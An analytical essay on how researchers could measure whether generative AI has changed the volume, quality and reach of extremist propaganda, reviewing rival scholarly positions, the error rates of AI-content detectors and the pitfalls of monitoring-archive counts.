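# Measuring whether generative AI has changed extremist propaganda output

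## What is being measured and why the answer is disputed

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video in response to a request. It reached a mass public in late 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Extremist propaganda is material made to promote, justify or recruit for a violent extremist movement, such as a magazine, a sermon, a film of an attack or a meme. In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, a study of how the Islamic State (IS) takes up technology, Broekaert and Clarke date the first AI images from the group's supporters to around 2023. Governments and researchers have warned ever since that AI would give extremists more propaganda, better propaganda and a larger audience for it. Specialists who agree on most of the facts still disagree about whether that has happened, partly because they are measuring different things.

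Deciding whose work to count is part of the difficulty. An official outlet is a media body that a group runs itself, like the one behind al-Naba, the weekly newsletter of IS. A supporter outlet is run by sympathisers outside the group's direct control, like the Qimam Electronic Foundation, a pro-IS body that gives advice on technology and security. In *Generation ‘Slop Jihad’* (2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which monitors extremism online, put the number of supporter outlets for IS alone at more than 107, some of them partly defunct. Many individual supporters also have their own TikTok or Telegram accounts. According to Broekaert and Clarke, IS supporters usually try a new technology first and the group's official media approve it later. A researcher who reads only al-Naba could therefore report no change while a colleague studying TikTok finds many AI videos.

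The outer boundary of the category is even less clear. Some makers of the AI videos that ISD collected support IS or al-Qaeda. Others belong to online fandoms of mass killers, or are trolls who mostly want views. Whether a troll's video counts as extremist propaganda, and therefore what the totals are, depends on how strictly one reads "made to promote". AI's role also varies. A poster that an image generator made from a typed request is AI-generated, while a sermon that a preacher wrote and a chatbot translated is AI-assisted. ISD's definition covers both because it includes content produced "in part, or in whole" by AI.

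### Use, change and cause

Warnings about generative AI and extremist propaganda tend to conflate three claims: that extremists use AI, that their output has changed, and that AI caused the change.

Use is the easiest to prove, because a single authenticated item is enough. After IS gunmen attacked Crocus City Hall in Moscow in March 2024, for example, an IS supporter circulated an AI-generated news bulletin about the attack.

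Showing change requires a comparison between two dates, with the same measure and the same method of collection. Writers easily move from evidence of use to claims of change. An article from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, describes the use of generative AI for instructions and training as "increasingly common" in pro-IS propaganda networks, then gives an example from March 2025. The example is evidence of use, but a claim of increase needs counts from more than one date.

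Showing that generative AI caused a change requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened over the same years without it. ISD describes a TikTok user who makes AI videos in which SpongeBob characters re-enact scenes from IS propaganda. IS supporters were already sharing SpongeBob memes in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. AI made these videos possible, or at least much easier, but it is hard to say how many cruder ones the same person would have made without it. Besides AI, ISD names a younger generation of supporters, new platforms and stronger recommendation algorithms as causes, and it dates the first turn towards far-right internet humour to 2020 and 2021.

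### Volume, quality and reach

"Output" is also ambiguous. It can mean volume (how much extremists produce), quality (how credible and persuasive the material is), or reach (how many people see it).

Suppose a network posts 100 videos a month and draws 50,000 views, or 500 per video. AI tools then let it post 300. If its audience has no more time to watch, its total reach stays at 50,000 views and the average drops to 167 per video. But real audiences aren't fixed like this, and posting more videos gives a recommendation algorithm more chances to find one that it promotes widely, so reach could also jump. *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Lai, Nimmo and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the link between scale of production and ability to reach an audience as complex and nonlinear.

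Quality can also change independently of other measures. Much of the new material is AI slop, low-quality content that people generate cheaply and in large amounts. But persuasiveness is not the same as polish. According to ISD, the makers of these videos want clips that young viewers recognise and pass on, rather than sophisticated ones, so they borrow popular templates such as the football "fan cam". A researcher scoring production values could therefore report a decline while another, counting views of the same videos, reported a rise.

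Another common figure is share, the number of AI-generated items divided by all items in a defined sample. It is a poor guide to volume. If an outlet that drew one poster a day by hand switches to generating one a day, its share rises from 0 to 100 per cent while its output stays the same.

### Four questions for any study

Lai and colleagues developed their list of requirements in a workshop with sixteen participants, some of whom investigate AI abuses and others of whom measure social change. The group tried to work out how to measure AI's effect in seven areas of concern, including scams, elections and medical care. Extremist propaganda was not one of the seven, but the four questions the workshop produced fit it well.

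The first concerns how the researchers will know that AI made an item, which six of the seven scenarios depended on. People can look for visual flaws, run software classifiers, or rely on watermarks and other records of origin, but all of these methods have gaps. Detection errors affect every later figure. If analysts get better at spotting AI images from one year to the next, the measured share rises even when the true share stays the same.

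A study also needs a baseline, the level of the measure before extremists took up generative AI. Scams have one because people were already recording losses years earlier. Influence operations mostly lack one because the older literature consists largely of unsystematic case studies. Propaganda falls somewhere between, since anyone with the back issues can count the pages of a weekly newsletter, but few people were counting supporters' posts consistently in 2021. Even large monitoring projects may not be designed to provide a baseline. ISD's *Coordinating through Chaos* (2026) tracked hundreds of accounts on Facebook, TikTok and Instagram, plus channels on several messaging apps, but states that it offers a snapshot and was not meant to determine the overall size of IS networks online.

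Measurement also depends on how controlled the system is. A hospital that logs each use of AI and each patient's outcome is a fairly closed system with good records, while a democracy is a sprawling one. Official outlets are closer to the hospital because they have few makers and publish dated issues, although outsiders have no log of the tools they use. Supporter networks are more like the democracy. They spread over many platforms, moderators keep deleting parts of them, and no single observer sees the whole.

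Finally, AI's effect is hard to separate from other causes. Lai and colleagues take the example of people who ignore an evacuation order in a disaster. An AI-generated rumour might have misled them, but they might also have missed the order, misunderstood it or lacked the money to leave. The same problem applies to jihadist media. ISD links a decline in the sophistication of IS media to the group's loss of territory in Iraq and Syria and the decentralisation that followed. Changes in moderation or a new app popular with teenagers could also raise or lower output, regardless of AI.

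Few researchers had met these conditions when the Carnegie team reviewed 86 articles and reports from 2019 to 2024 on the harms of generative AI to the information environment, a field much wider than extremism. Just over a third expressed fear that AI would undermine democratic decisions, and just over a fifth that it would make influence operations easier to scale. Only nine claimed to measure any impact, all through one-off surveys or experiments. Researchers asked people whether they could tell AI content from human content or trusted themselves to do so, or tested whether exposure affected their memory. These are studies of how audiences respond, so they bear on quality at most. None tracked how much anyone was producing or how many people viewed it. The review stops at 2024 and researchers have done more since, but the lack of measurement it found explains why so much of the argument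 has relied on expectation. David Wells made a similar complaint in 2024, writing for the Middle East Institute that coverage of AI alternated between distant catastrophe and present harm.

### The rival positions

The fullest sceptical case comes from Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin, in the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026). They start from the idea of an affordance, the psychologist James Gibson's term for what an environment offers an animal or person. A tree can offer food, shelter or a lookout. A tool's affordances are what users can do with it, whatever its designer intended. The Provisional IRA, for instance, used a Swiss parking timer in its bombs. An affordance is false when a tool looks useful but isn't.

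The three authors judge what generative AI offers terrorists by its capability, availability and effect. They condensed these criteria from two existing lists of features, 19 in all, that make a technology attractive to violent groups. They admit that nobody has tested either list empirically.

They conclude that AI improves efficiency, but find limited evidence that it fundamentally alters terrorism. On capability, they accept that AI makes propaganda faster and cheaper to produce at scale, at some risk to its quality and to the user's security. On availability, the tools are free or cheap and easy to use, though only 13 per cent of people in Chad were online in 2025. Their doubts are mostly about effect. Audiences choose what to attend to and filter it through their existing beliefs. Everyone else is also publishing more, and abundant information makes attention scarce, as the economist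 Herbert Simon observed in 1971. Followers may also think less of a group that uses AI to produce its messages, and this risk may be greatest for jihadists, who prize religious authority.

This is a good argument against assuming an effect, but it is weaker as evidence that there is none, because the low effect is largely inferred from communication theory. The paper's statement that terrorist use has so far been "low-stakes, low-impact" relies on a July 2024 report that was nearly two years old when the paper was published. The paper also notes that terrorists have been early adopters of communication technology, from newspapers to social media, and are conservative mainly about weapons. This weakens the sceptical case a little for propaganda, leaving it stronger for attacks.

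In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Byman and Subrahmanian (2026) expect AI to lower the barriers to propaganda, recruitment and planning without transforming terrorism overnight. According to HSToday's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Terrorism by Expanding Existing Threats*, AI will make existing activities faster, cheaper and more accessible, and will reinforce current trends such as decentralised movements and lone attackers. A terrorism scholar writing in Asia Times found the brief convincing, but asked whether different groups think about the technology in the same way. Sceptics also expect propaganda to become cheaper to make, so on this point the two sides differ mainly in emphasis.

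Heath (2026), in *Closing the Gap*, an article for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET), sounds much further away. He contrasts scholars who see terrorist adoption of AI as "ad hoc and experimental" with recent research that treats AI as a "force multiplier", a military term for something that makes a force more effective without adding people. Heath sides with the second view, but his question is whether AI companies and governments should treat terrorism as its own risk category, and his evidence is mostly about recruitment, attack planning and weapons. A group could gain a great deal from AI in those areas without changing how much propaganda it publishes.

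The same goes for Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist movement. Juelich (2026) reports in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* that Boko Haram has built AI into combat and daily operations, and said in a Lawfare interview that the group had moved well past propaganda while analysts were still debating it. If so, counts of propaganda would miss the more important change. "Force multiplier" does sometimes refer to propaganda, as in an Atlantic Council brief that calls generative AI a force multiplier for propaganda and radicalisation. That use needs a number, either for the extra items produced per hour of work or for the extra viewers or recruits per item.

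ISD's researchers make the strongest claim about propaganda, reporting "a fundamental transformation in the aesthetics of jihadist propaganda online". They are describing the look and format of videos that supporters and hangers-on post, chiefly on TikTok, whereas the CTC Sentinel writers ask whether terrorists can do things they could not do before. The two groups can both be right despite seeming to contradict each other. ISD's evidence cannot show how common the new style is, though, because its researchers looked for AI videos and their sample contains nothing else.

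Some disagreements remain after this sorting, including whether jihadists use generative AI at all. A footnote in CTC Sentinel cites an unpublished paper in which the scholar Thomas Hegghammer writes that they appear not to be using it, for lack of operational need. That is hard to reconcile with the Boko Haram case, and it is consistent with the supporter videos only if "jihadists" means members of armed groups.

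The other disagreement is about how much a small effect matters. Broekaert and Clarke find little evidence that AI propaganda has enlarged audiences, brought in more recruits or led to violence, which is close to the sceptics' reading. They still worry, because slightly more appealing content and a few more translations might win over a handful of people, which can be enough for an attack. The CTC Sentinel article counters that spending money and attention on AI-enabled terrorism takes them away from other counterterrorism work. A handful of recruits would not show up in counts of posts or views, so better data on output could not settle this disagreement.

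## Telling whether an item was made with AI

Analysts can look for visual flaws, run classifiers, check records of origin and sometimes draw on the maker's own statement about the tools used. Each method misses some AI-made items, and visual inspection and classifiers also wrongly flag some items made without AI.

### Inspection by eye

An analyst checking a video by eye looks for a lopsided face, eyes that don't line up, or sound that is out of sync with the picture. Generators leave fewer of these flaws each year, so an analyst whose skill stays the same will catch a smaller share of AI-made items over time. This can make the share of propaganda made with AI look flat when it is rising.

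On the Reddit forum r/RealOrAI, people post pictures and clips and ask strangers whether AI made them. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (2026) compared the forum's collective verdicts with verified answers. The forum was right 72.3 per cent of the time and caught 80 per cent of the AI posts, but it also mistook about a third of the real posts (55) for AI. Video was easiest, with three AI clips missed and eight real ones mistaken for AI. Photographs were hardest. People who visit a forum with that name are probably already suspicious, and an analyst looking for AI propaganda may be too.

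Readers do worse with text. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, cite earlier experiments in which people barely beat chance. Knowing the genre doesn't seem to help much. For *Is AI-Generated Extremism Credible?*, researchers used AI to generate paragraphs in the style of IS magazines and posts in the style of forums for incels, an online subculture of men who blame women for their lack of sexual partners. Leading specialists gave the fakes high credibility scores.

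### Automated classifiers for images

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples of human and AI work, then scores each new item and flags those above a threshold as AI-made. Its sensitivity is the proportion of AI items it flags, and its specificity is the proportion of human-made items it does not flag. The false-positive rate is the proportion of human-made items it wrongly flags, so a detector with 95 per cent specificity has a false-positive rate of 5 per cent.

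The share of AI images a detector catches and the share of real photographs it wrongly flags both depend heavily on the test material. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online, many with claims about public events, and 638 real photographs of similar subjects. It includes an AI image only if the creator's admission, an original photograph or a published investigation showed how it was made. Ten specialised visual detectors caught 27.6 per cent of the AI images on average and wrongly flagged 11.6 per cent of the photographs. Eight general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots that accept pictures, did better, catching 51.9 per cent and wrongly flagging 5.6 per cent. The best of them, Gemini-3.8-Flash, caught 60 per cent and wrongly flagged 1.6 per cent. Combining several detectors recovers only some of the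 misses, because at least three quarters of the 24 systems tested labelled the same 37 per cent of AI images as real.

The same detectors do much better on other tests. One of them, PE-518, averaged 95 per cent on eight older benchmarks, using a score that weights AI and real images equally, but scored only 60.6 per cent on the circulating images, where guessing would get 50. It scored 90.9 per cent on Chameleon, a set of realistic pictures taken mostly from sites where people show off AI art. *Detecting AI-Generated Content on Social Media with Multi-modal Language Models* (2026) reports 86 per cent accuracy on Chameleon for a detector that a social platform put into service, but that is weak evidence of how well it handles images in circulation. The platform also ran the detector only on posts with more than 500 views, so it would not have checked a supporter's video with 300 views.

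It is unclear how far these rates apply to extremist material, because Yu and colleagues left out obviously stylised artwork, and much of what ISD collected, such as cartoon re-enactments, is stylised. Their finding that detectors rarely notice small edits probably does apply. The team had the original photograph for 20 AI edits, and in 17 of those pairs most systems accepted both versions as real. In one pair, somebody had removed two parked vehicles to suggest that a fire hazard was gone, and no system told the versions apart. A count based on such detectors would miss most real photographs that AI had only partly altered.

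### Classifiers for text, especially Arabic

Text gives detectors less evidence. Some detectors measure how predictable each next word is, since language models tend to choose likely words. Others learn from examples to tell AI text from human text. Arabic matters most for jihadist propaganda, because al-Naba appears in Arabic and supporters then translate it.

Khairallah and Zubiaga (2025), in *ALHD*, assembled 405,456 Arabic texts from news, social media and reviews, a quarter written by people and the rest by three AI models. They tested detectors on a sample with equal numbers of human and AI texts. Language models they trained for the task averaged 90 per cent accuracy. When they excluded news from the training data and then tested on news, the average fell to about 62 per cent, and the best model reached 77 per cent. General chat models that they simply asked for a verdict scored about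 50 per cent, which is chance. Unless somebody trains a detector on jihadist newsletters, the lower accuracy on an unfamiliar genre is a better guide than the 90 per cent to how well detectors would work on al-Naba.

A detector can also score well on a benchmark by relying on incidental differences between the human and machine texts. *GATech at AbjadGenEval Shared Task* (2026) describes contest data in which human-written Arabic texts average 632 words and machine-written ones 303, so a program that only measured length would do fairly well.

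Commercial tools vary even more. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 tools on Arabic articles. The best, Originality.AI, caught every AI article and wrongly flagged 8 per cent of the human ones. ZeroGPT wrongly flagged 38 per cent. GPT-4o, a chatbot model rather than a purpose-built detector, cleared 99 per cent of human articles but caught only 15.5 per cent of AI ones. The researchers had to enter articles into the commercial tools by hand and used only 100 human-written ones, so Originality.AI's true rate of wrongly flagging human articles could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 15 per cent.

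AI-written text is harder to detect in short posts than in articles. The detectors in *Beyond speculation* (2025), a study of disinformation in many languages, caught about half of AI-written social media posts while wrongly flagging 1.1 per cent of human ones. All these figures may now overstate how well detectors work, because the tests used text from models that newer ones have replaced. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) cites evidence that detectors flag output from older and smaller models more easily.

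### Watermarks, origin records and admissions

A watermark is a signal that the generator puts into its output, either a visible logo or a hidden pattern that software can read. An origin record describes how a file came about. Under Content Credentials, an industry standard, a camera or editing program stores this record with a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the file. Anyone can later check whether the file still matches the hash.

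A watermark or record is strong evidence that an item was made with AI, although Lai and colleagues warn that people can fake watermarks as well as remove or ignore them. The absence of both is much weaker evidence that an item was made without AI, because standards are hard to enforce on open-source models, which anyone can run without the developer's involvement, and because ordinary reposting strips information from items. Yu and colleagues gave detectors the same images with and without the surrounding post. GPT-5.6-sol rejected a picture of a train because it carried the logo of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, then accepted it as news footage once the researchers had cropped the logo out. On twelve posts where cropping removed both a sign of AI generation and the text of the claim, the general-purpose models' detection rate fell by an average of 45 points.

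Platforms also ask users to declare AI content. TikTok requires a label on realistic AI material and may add one itself when a file arrives with Content Credentials. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling et al., 2025) examined the top 30 search results for 13 hashtags in Spain, Germany and Poland in June 2025. About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI imagery, and only around half of those carried a label. On Instagram, three of the 13 AI posts were labelled, a small sample. The team identified AI content mainly by hand, and annotators are most likely to miss unlabelled items, so the real labelling rate may have been lower.

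Besides its official label, TikTok accepts a hashtag or a remark in the description as disclosure that an item was made with AI. A researcher who collects only the label will miss these disclosures, and users may have to expand a long description to see them.

### Generated and assisted items

Sometimes the only evidence that an item was made with AI is a statement by its maker. In May 2025 a user of TechHaven, a chat room on a server run by IS supporters, shared a video of a man reading an al-Naba editorial aloud in Arabic, with English subtitles. *AI-powered Translation* (Bolpagni, 2025) reports that the accompanying comment credited Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, with the transcription and translation. The recording came from the Al-Battar Foundation, a supporter outlet that had released more than seventy such readings since February 2024. Without that comment, an analyst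 would have noted only a human voice, a newsletter cover and subtitles, none of which indicated AI use.

An AI-generated image carries whatever flaws and statistical patterns the generator leaves in it. AI translation, transcription and editing produce words, which a person can correct and then set in an ordinary font or read aloud. The United Nations reported in July 2025, according to Asia Times, that al-Shabaab, al-Qaeda's Somali affiliate, was using AI to translate its messages into several languages. Readers of those translations see only a message in their own language. Counts of visibly synthetic items therefore understate how much extremists use AI, and they may understate it most for groups that put most of their effort into text.

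Text detectors flag some AI-assisted writing, but inconsistently. Almohaimeed and colleagues asked ten models to polish human-written Arabic articles, changing 10, 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the text. Originality.AI classified 92 per cent of the original articles as human-written. When Mistral or Gemma-3 was asked to change 10 per cent of the text, that figure fell to 12 per cent, but when Claude 4 Sonnet was given the same request, it was 90 per cent. Part of the gap arose because the models changed different amounts of text. By a measure of shared vocabulary, Claude's versions overlapped 89 per cent with the originals, Mistral's 65 per cent and Gemma-3's 45 per cent. Even so, a detector whose results vary this much between editing tools does not provide a stable measure of AI assistance.

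Whether a detector is wrong to flag an article that a person wrote and AI polished depends on what the study counts. If the study counts only AI-generated text, a detector that flags 88 per cent of these articles has a very high false-positive rate. If the study counts anything AI had a part in, as ISD's definition does, the same detector has correctly identified 88 per cent of them. An error rate means little until researchers say which definition they are using, and a rate measured under one definition can't be used to correct a count made under the other.

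### From flagged items to a true share

When AI-made items are rare, even a fairly accurate detector can overstate their share. In a hypothetical collection of 10,000 posts, 200 (2 per cent) are AI-made. A detector with 90 per cent sensitivity and 95 per cent specificity would correctly flag 180 of these, but would also wrongly flag 5 per cent of the 9,800 human posts, or 490. The 670 flagged posts would make up 6.7 per cent of the collection, more than three times the true share, and only about 27 per cent of them would be AI-made.

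The error is correctable if the researcher knows the detector's rates. The flagged share is a sum of true and false alarms:

flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the numbers above, the corrected share is (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017 / 0.85 = 0.02, or 2 per cent, which matches the true share. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

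The estimate depends most on the assumed specificity. If the true specificity is 95 per cent but the researcher assumes 96, the formula returns 3.1 per cent instead of 2. Assuming 94 gives 0.8, and assuming 93 gives slightly less than zero, which is impossible. Sensitivity matters far less, and assuming 80 per cent instead of 90 raises the estimate only to 2.3. Nearly all the posts are human-made, so a small change in the assumed error rate for them shifts the estimate more than a large change in the rate for the few AI-made ones.

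With published error rates, a collection whose true share was 2 per cent would give these results:

| Detector and test | AI items caught | Human items wrongly flagged | Share it would flag | Flagged items that are AI-made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten visual detectors, average (Yu and colleagues) | 27.6% | 11.6% | 11.9% | 5% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash, images (Yu and colleagues) | 60.0% | 1.6% | 2.7% | 44% |
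| Originality.AI, Arabic articles (Almohaimeed and colleagues) | 100% | 8.0% | 9.8% | 20% |
| Multilingual detectors, short posts (*Beyond speculation*) | about 50% | 1.1% | 2.1% | 48% |

The flagged share in the last row is close to the true share only because the number of AI posts the detectors miss happens to be close to the number of human posts they wrongly flag. If the true share were 10 per cent, the same detectors would flag 6 per cent of posts.

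Published work often doesn't correct for detector errors. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*, ran detectors over 24.7 million posts about the 2024 US election and reported that AI had made about 12 per cent of images and 1.4 per cent of texts. Both detectors had scored 0.96 on F1, a measure that reflects both missed AI items and false alarms. If the two kinds of error were equally common, specificity was about 96 per cent, so the detectors would have wrongly flagged about 4 per cent of human-made items. Correcting for this lowers the image figure to about 9 per cent but makes the text figure negative, which is impossible. The text detector must therefore have had a specificity of at least 98.6 per cent on real posts, and the count doesn't show whether the true share was near 1.4 per cent or near zero.

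A better approach is to measure a detector's false alarms on text that predates generative AI. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) tested its detector on British and Swedish parliamentary documents from 2021 and 2021–22, as well as later ones. Any early document it flagged had to be a false alarm, and it flagged only one full text in each country. The approach would suit al-Naba, whose back issues provide human-written text in the right genre. But estimating a specificity of about 95 per cent to within one percentage point takes roughly 1,800 such items, and a small outlet may not have published that many.

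Classifying a document paragraph by paragraph, and counting it as AI-made if any paragraph triggers the detector, raises the false-alarm rate. The parliamentary researchers also tried this method, and it produced more mistakes. If a detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of human-written paragraphs, independently of one another, it will flag about 18 per cent of human-written documents that are twenty paragraphs long.

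*Beyond speculation* provides a rough example of a baseline. Its detectors flagged 0.93 per cent of disinformation texts from 2021 as AI-generated, and 1.85 per cent from 2023. The 2021 figure is close to the 1.1 per cent expected from false alarms alone. If the error rates for short posts hold for this material, the formula gives an AI-generated share of about 1.5 per cent for 2023, or 1.9 per cent if the 2021 figure is used as the false-positive rate. The doubling in the flagged share therefore probably reflects a rise in AI-generated texts from almost none to a little under 2 per cent.

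### Estimating a share from word frequencies

Researchers can look for signs of AI use across a large body of text without judging each item. Language models use certain words more often than people do. Liang and colleagues found that in reviews submitted to one AI conference after ChatGPT's release, "meticulous" was about 35 times as likely to occur in a sentence as before, and "commendable" about ten times. The frequency of such words across thousands of reviews can help researchers estimate how many involved AI, although one such word in a single review proves nothing.

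In one method, researchers collect human text from before ChatGPT, have a model write matching texts from the same instructions, and measure how often each adjective appears in each set. They then treat new texts as a mixture of human and AI writing, and find the AI fraction, α, that makes the observed words most probable. Suppose, to simplify, that a word occurs in 1 per cent of human sentences and 11 per cent of AI ones. If it occurs in 2 per cent of the new sentences, α is about 10 per cent. The real calculation combines hundreds of adjectives. The researchers estimated that AI had modified 10.6 per cent of sentences in reviews for one conference and 16.9 per cent for another, and found no significant sign of AI in reviews for the Nature journals.

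*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the method outside academia. Among 687,241 consumer complaints, the estimated share of AI-assisted text rose from 1.5 per cent before ChatGPT, which was all error, to 15.3 per cent in August 2023 and 17.7 per cent a year later. It reached about 24 per cent for corporate press releases and nearly 14 per cent for United Nations ones. Growth slowed after 2023, perhaps because people who wanted the tools already had them, or because newer models may write in ways the method no longer recognises. The two explanations can't be separated using these data.

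A validation table in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) gives an estimated AI share of 1.8 per cent when the true share was zero, and 4.6 per cent when it was 2.5 per cent. If only a small share of propaganda were made with AI, errors this large would obscure it. Subtracting 1.8 from the second estimate gives 2.8 per cent, which is close to the true share. This correction works only if the 1.8-point error stays the same as topics and writers change.

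The approach also depends on how the researchers prompt the model for their AI sample. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, point to two studies of this type that examined the same computer science abstracts and arrived at 18 and 35 per cent. Kobak's group does without AI samples. They take the share of papers containing a given word each year from 2018 to 2022, extend the trend line, and compare it with what happened. By December 2025 the word "these" appeared in 50 per cent of biomedical abstracts, against an expected 33. Even if every AI-assisted abstract used the word, at least this fraction must be AI-assisted:

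(observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.25

Using many marker words tightens the bound, since nearly every AI-assisted paper will contain at least one of them. By December 2025, 68 per cent of abstracts and 89 per cent of full papers showed AI assistance by this method. In simulations with 100,000 documents a year, the estimate stayed within two percentage points of the true value.

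The trend line becomes less reliable the further it gets from 2022, because people may pick up the models' vocabulary without using the models, or avoid words that have become known as signs of AI. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) describes how "delve" became rarer after commentators singled it out, while less well-known markers kept rising. That study also applies the trend-line method to Korean, where words change form far more than in English. Something similar should be possible in Arabic.

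Detector scores, like word frequencies, can be used to estimate how much text is machine-written. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compared the average detector score of 300 posts from before ChatGPT with that of counterparts four models wrote for each post. If the gap is 2 points and a community's average later rises by 0.1 relative to comparison communities, about 5 per cent of its posts have become machine-written. Using comparison communities accounts for changes that affect everyone, which would be useful when studying supporter channels.

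No published study appears to have applied word-frequency estimation to extremist text. *Beyond speculation* is the closest in subject, but it classifies items one by one. Kobak's approach looks more practical than Liang's because it needs old issues and a list of marker words, whereas Liang's needs a model to write sample propaganda. The difficulty is the small sample. If an outlet publishes 500 articles a year, chance alone can move the share containing a common word by four percentage points either way, so wholesale adoption of AI would be detectable but its use in 2 per cent of articles would not.

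These methods detect AI editing as well as AI writing, so they might pick up the machine translation that inspection misses. The English versions of al-Naba would be a natural place to try them. But a change of human translator would also shift the vocabulary, and an outsider could not easily tell that the translator had changed.

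## What monitoring archives and case reports have found

Most public evidence about extremists' use of generative AI comes from monitoring groups. Their analysts follow extremist channels, save what they find and write up the cases that seem new or important. One of the best known groups is Tech Against Terrorism, which grew out of a United Nations project in 2016 and has five to ten staff. Its founder, Adam Hadley, described its work in a July 2025 interview, CTC Sentinel's *A View from the CT Foxhole*. Analysts look for terrorist material and verify that an organisation on the US terrorist list made it. Software then alerts the platform hosting the item, archives a copy and creates a hash that other platforms can use to find duplicates.

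The Middle East Media Research Institute (MEMRI), based in Washington, works like a news agency for specialists. A typical case report is its *Pro-Al-Qaeda Media Group Publishes Arabic Translation Of Online Guides To AI Chatbots*, from February 2024. The group had published a 50-page book on using chatbots, translated from four English articles already on the internet. It had earlier translated guides to messaging apps, antivirus software and virtual private networks. The book is evidence of interest in AI, but it also looks like the latest in a series of technical handbooks that the group would have kept producing anyway.

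### The 2023 briefing

In November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, Tech Against Terrorism published a briefing on early extremist use of generative AI. The organisation had archived more than 5,000 AI-generated items, a small fraction of the terrorist content its analysts find in a year. *Early Terrorist Adoption of Generative AI*, a summary on its website, describes individual cases from the briefing. A channel with 360 messages on a popular messaging app shared racist, antisemitic and pro-Nazi images, allegedly made with an ordinary app from the Google Play store. A pro-al-Qaeda outlet had issued four posters using images that were "highly likely" to be AI-generated. An IS supporter claimed to have transcribed and translated a speech by the group's leadership with an open-source AI tool. A pro-IS technical support group had published a guide to using ChatGPT safely.

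The evidence for these cases is uneven. The evidence for the speech is the supporter's own claim, for the posters an analyst's judgement of how they looked, and for the neo-Nazi images the channel's description of its methods. Tech Against Terrorism acknowledged this and called what it had seen "tentative experimentation", though it expected more serious use to follow. Its *Terrorist Use of Generative AI* lists six ways extremists could exploit the technology, including mass translation, wholly synthetic speeches and messages tailored to individuals, but these are forecasts. It judged that AI was at the time chiefly helping people make their usual content faster.

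An outside reader was also cautious about the briefing. In *The Next Paradigm-Shattering Threat*, Wells (2024) called the 5,000 items a fairly small data set and saw little sign of systematic use of generative AI.

It is unclear whether extremists made all of the 5,000 items. The briefing describes them as produced by extremists, but the website describes them as "shared in terrorist and violent extremist spaces". Extremist channels also share plenty of material from elsewhere, such as news pictures, jokes and images of war. If a stranger made an AI picture of a ruined street in Gaza and an IS supporter reposted it, the picture would fit the website's description but not the briefing's.

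The briefing and the website also compare the 5,000 items with different totals. In the briefing, they are a small fraction of all the terrorist content the organisation finds, which suggests that AI was marginal. On the website, they are a fraction of the AI-generated extremist material on the internet, which suggests that the problem was much larger than the archive. Both can be true, but someone who reads only the briefing will be reassured, while someone who reads only the website will be alarmed.

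### How the number grew

Wired reported the same month that Tech Against Terrorism was finding about 5,000 AI-generated items a week, a rate rather than a total like the briefing's figure. The Jerusalem Post, summarising the Wired story, added that Hadley had seen a surge in such content, particularly about the Israel-Hamas war, which had begun a month earlier.

Tech Against Terrorism's *OpenAI Report Highlights Need to Tackle Disinformation Actors* responds to OpenAI's first report on misuse, published in May 2024. It gives the next figure for the archive, more than 20,000 AI-generated items. The archive took about seven months after the briefing to reach that size, growing by roughly 500 items a week. At 5,000 a week, it would have taken three weeks.

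A later figure makes the weekly rate look even less plausible as a count of terrorist propaganda. In autumn 2025 the organisation tested how much terrorist content it could report in a month, and reported 10,000 web addresses in 30 days, a volume it called unprecedented. At 5,000 a week, AI items alone would come to about 21,000 a month, twice that number for all terrorist content. The weekly figure may have covered AI content about the war in general, or a total may have been mistaken for a weekly rate between the interview and publication.

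| When | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023, briefing | over 5,000 | AI items archived so far |
| November 2023, Wired | about 5,000 a week | AI items that analysts were finding |
| Mid-2024 | over 20,000 | AI items archived so far |
| 2024 | over 46,000 | Files in the archive of verified terrorist media, AI or not |
| Later | 53,990 | Files in the same archive |
| October to November 2025 | 10,000 in 30 days | Web addresses with verified terrorist content, AI or not |

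The 20,000 AI items and the 46,000 files that Tech Against Terrorism held in its main archive in 2024 seem to be overlapping collections at best. The main archive admits only verified material, while the organisation's examples of AI use include supporters and neo-Nazi channels that might never qualify. Dividing the first figure by the second would give an AI share of 43 per cent, which is almost certainly wrong and would contradict the organisation's own view that AI items were a small part of what it found.

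Even without these problems, a total of this kind can't show a trend. An archive keeps its copies after platforms delete the originals, so it can only grow. If analysts save 1,000 AI items in one year, 800 in the next and 600 in the third, the total reaches 2,400 even though the yearly number has fallen by 40 per cent.

Publishing yearly additions would solve only part of the problem, because the number of items that analysts save depends on what they do as well as on what extremists do:

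AI items archived in a year = extremist items posted × AI share × fraction that analysts see × fraction of the AI items seen that they recognise

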